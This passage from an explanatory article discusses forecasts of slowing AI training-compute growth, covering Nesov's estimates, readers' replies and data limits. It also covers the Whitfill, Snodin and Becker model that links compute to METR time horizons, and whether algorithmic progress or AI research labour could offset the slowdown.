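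One reader replied that the fall to 1.4 was too steep. He calculated growth from physical quantities instead of dollars. For the next three years, he expected performance per unit of chip area to grow by a factor of 1.35 a year, production of AI chips by 1.65, and the share of them used in the largest run by 1.5. These multiply to 3.3, close to Nesov's 3.55. After the slowdown, the share could no longer rise, but he expected production to grow by a factor of 1.3 a year and performance by 1.2. Together these give 1.56 a year, so the second 2,000-fold gain would take 17 years instead of 22.

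The reader suspected that Nesov's figure left out falling profit margins. Nesov answered that margins make up at most 60% of a system's cost, so eliminating them would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Most of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about spending. If spending rose by 10% a year instead of staying flat, compute would grow by a factor of 1.1 × 1.4, or 1.54, a year, which almost matches the reader's estimate. Both estimates for the 2030s are guesses, but in both, compute grows far more slowly than it does today.

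Another reader thought that hardware might do unusually well before 2030, as chip makers' higher research spending produced results and competition reduced Nvidia's margins. He estimated that lower margins alone could cut the cost of a data centre by 30% to 60%. But he expected chip factories to run short of capacity around 2028, which would slow growth even if investors kept paying.

Nesov added that later compute might be less useful because developers will run out of text. The problem is worst for models that use only a small part of their network for each token (a word or piece of a word), since they need more training data. By his estimate, a model that uses 1/32 of its network at a time and trains with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would ideally need 400 trillion tokens. The largest disclosed datasets contained 36 to 40 trillion tokens. Repeating such a dataset five times works nearly as well as using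 new text, so it could provide the equivalent of up to 200 trillion tokens. The 2028 system could train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would need 1,400 trillion tokens. Developers could also train models on video or on problems with checkable answers, but Nesov was unsure how much either would help.

In autumn 2026, he described a similar slowdown in model size. He roughly estimated in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that the largest practical models had about two trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026. He expected 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032, so each tenfold increase would take twice as long as the one before. Developers rarely publish parameter counts, and model size depends on memory as well as computing speed, so his estimates are only indirect evidence about training compute.

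### Effects on forecasts of AI capability

A slowdown in compute growth matters mostly because it could slow improvements in AI itself. The most direct attempt to calculate this effect uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

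Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, noticed that OpenAI's research compute had grown at nearly the same rate. They built a model in which compute drives the time horizon in two ways. Developers use some of it to train models and some for experiments that lead to better algorithms. Let *Y* be the time horizon, *C* training compute, *E* compute for experiments and *A* the quality of algorithms. The model has two equations:

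***Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)**

**d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*¹⁻ᵝ × *E*^λ**

In the first equation, better algorithms have the same effect as more training compute. The second describes how quickly algorithms improve. In it, λ measures how much additional experiments speed up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better. Eventually these effects balance, and *A* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*.

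If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, the growth rate of the time horizon becomes:

**growth of *Y* = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute**

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Because compute and the time horizon both grew steadily, Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If OpenAI's compute grew by only 49% a year, the time horizon would double about every 21 months instead of every seven.

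The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as the press reported them in September 2025. It assumes that hardware keeps improving at its past rate and that compute growth after 2030 stays at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then slows. Models reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend implies. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

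Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose the growth rate halves at the start of 2028. A milestone that was due at the start of 2029 would arrive one year late, in 2030, while one due at the start of 2033 would arrive five years late, in 2038.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of published models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so comparing them shows the effect of compute alone. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose roughly linearly with compute, at a similar slope in both families. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers used their compute.

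The lines flattened slightly for the largest models, which suggests that extra compute may have diminishing returns. If the forecast allows for this, a one-week time horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

The test supports a steady link between training compute and the time horizon, but it provides little evidence about the role of experiments and algorithms, which supply about half of the effect in the model. The historical data can't settle their role either, because the number of researchers and the money spent on data also grew quickly between 2019 and 2025, and a model based on either could fit the same trend. Progress also sped up after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, without a matching change in compute.

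### Could better algorithms make up for less compute?

METR's own researchers expected a milder effect. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they wrote that limits on compute would slow growth in the time horizon "somewhat", and that more investment in algorithms would partly compensate.

The disagreement is about how much algorithms depend on compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of 3.5 a year, although their 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 37. If training compute also grows fourfold, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 14-fold. Suppose the growth of compute then falls to a factor of 1.49:

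| Assumption about algorithms | Annual gain from algorithms | Growth of effective compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 3.5 | 14 | 3.2 months |
| Progress doesn't depend on compute | 3.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 months |
| Progress slows in proportion to compute | 1.4 | 2.1 | 11 months |
| Progress speeds up enough to compensate | 9.4 | 14 | 3.2 months |

If algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute at all, the growth rate of effective compute falls by 37%. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, the rate falls by 71%. Algorithms would have to improve 9.4-fold a year to fully offset the slowdown in compute, which is far more than the central estimate for recent years.

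More researchers could supply some of that progress. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues assume that both people and compute improve algorithms, with people contributing about two-thirds, based on earlier estimates for OpenAI. If compute growth halves while OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The added staff make little difference because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute, and because compute also affects training directly.

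Research labour from AI systems could grow much faster than human staff. By the same estimates, if compute growth fell from 4-fold to 1.49-fold a year, effective research labour would have to grow about 12-fold a year to keep the time horizon on its old path. One sign of rapid growth is Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. If that lasted a year, spending would rise about 4,000-fold.

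Such a short burst is weak evidence about the long run, and spending on agents doesn't measure how much they contribute to research. Agents also need chips, and the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026. Labour could therefore grow 12-fold only if the agents also became more capable or took a larger share of chips from other users. Taking those chips from experiments would slow research.

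In their main model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the only constraint, so extra researchers of any kind would not help. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software fast enough to accelerate progress without more hardware. They acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that their forecast would no longer apply if such an acceleration began. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts that AI will automate much of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours, which would let AI complete one-month tasks sooner.

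Automation would therefore matter most if it arrived before the effects of slower compute growth. One person who replied to Nesov suggested that there may be time for this, because developers need years to learn how to use new compute well. He expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. He guessed that even if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed. Whitfill and colleagues leave out most of this delay, so their model probably predicts a slowdown too early, even if it is right about how far progress eventually slows.
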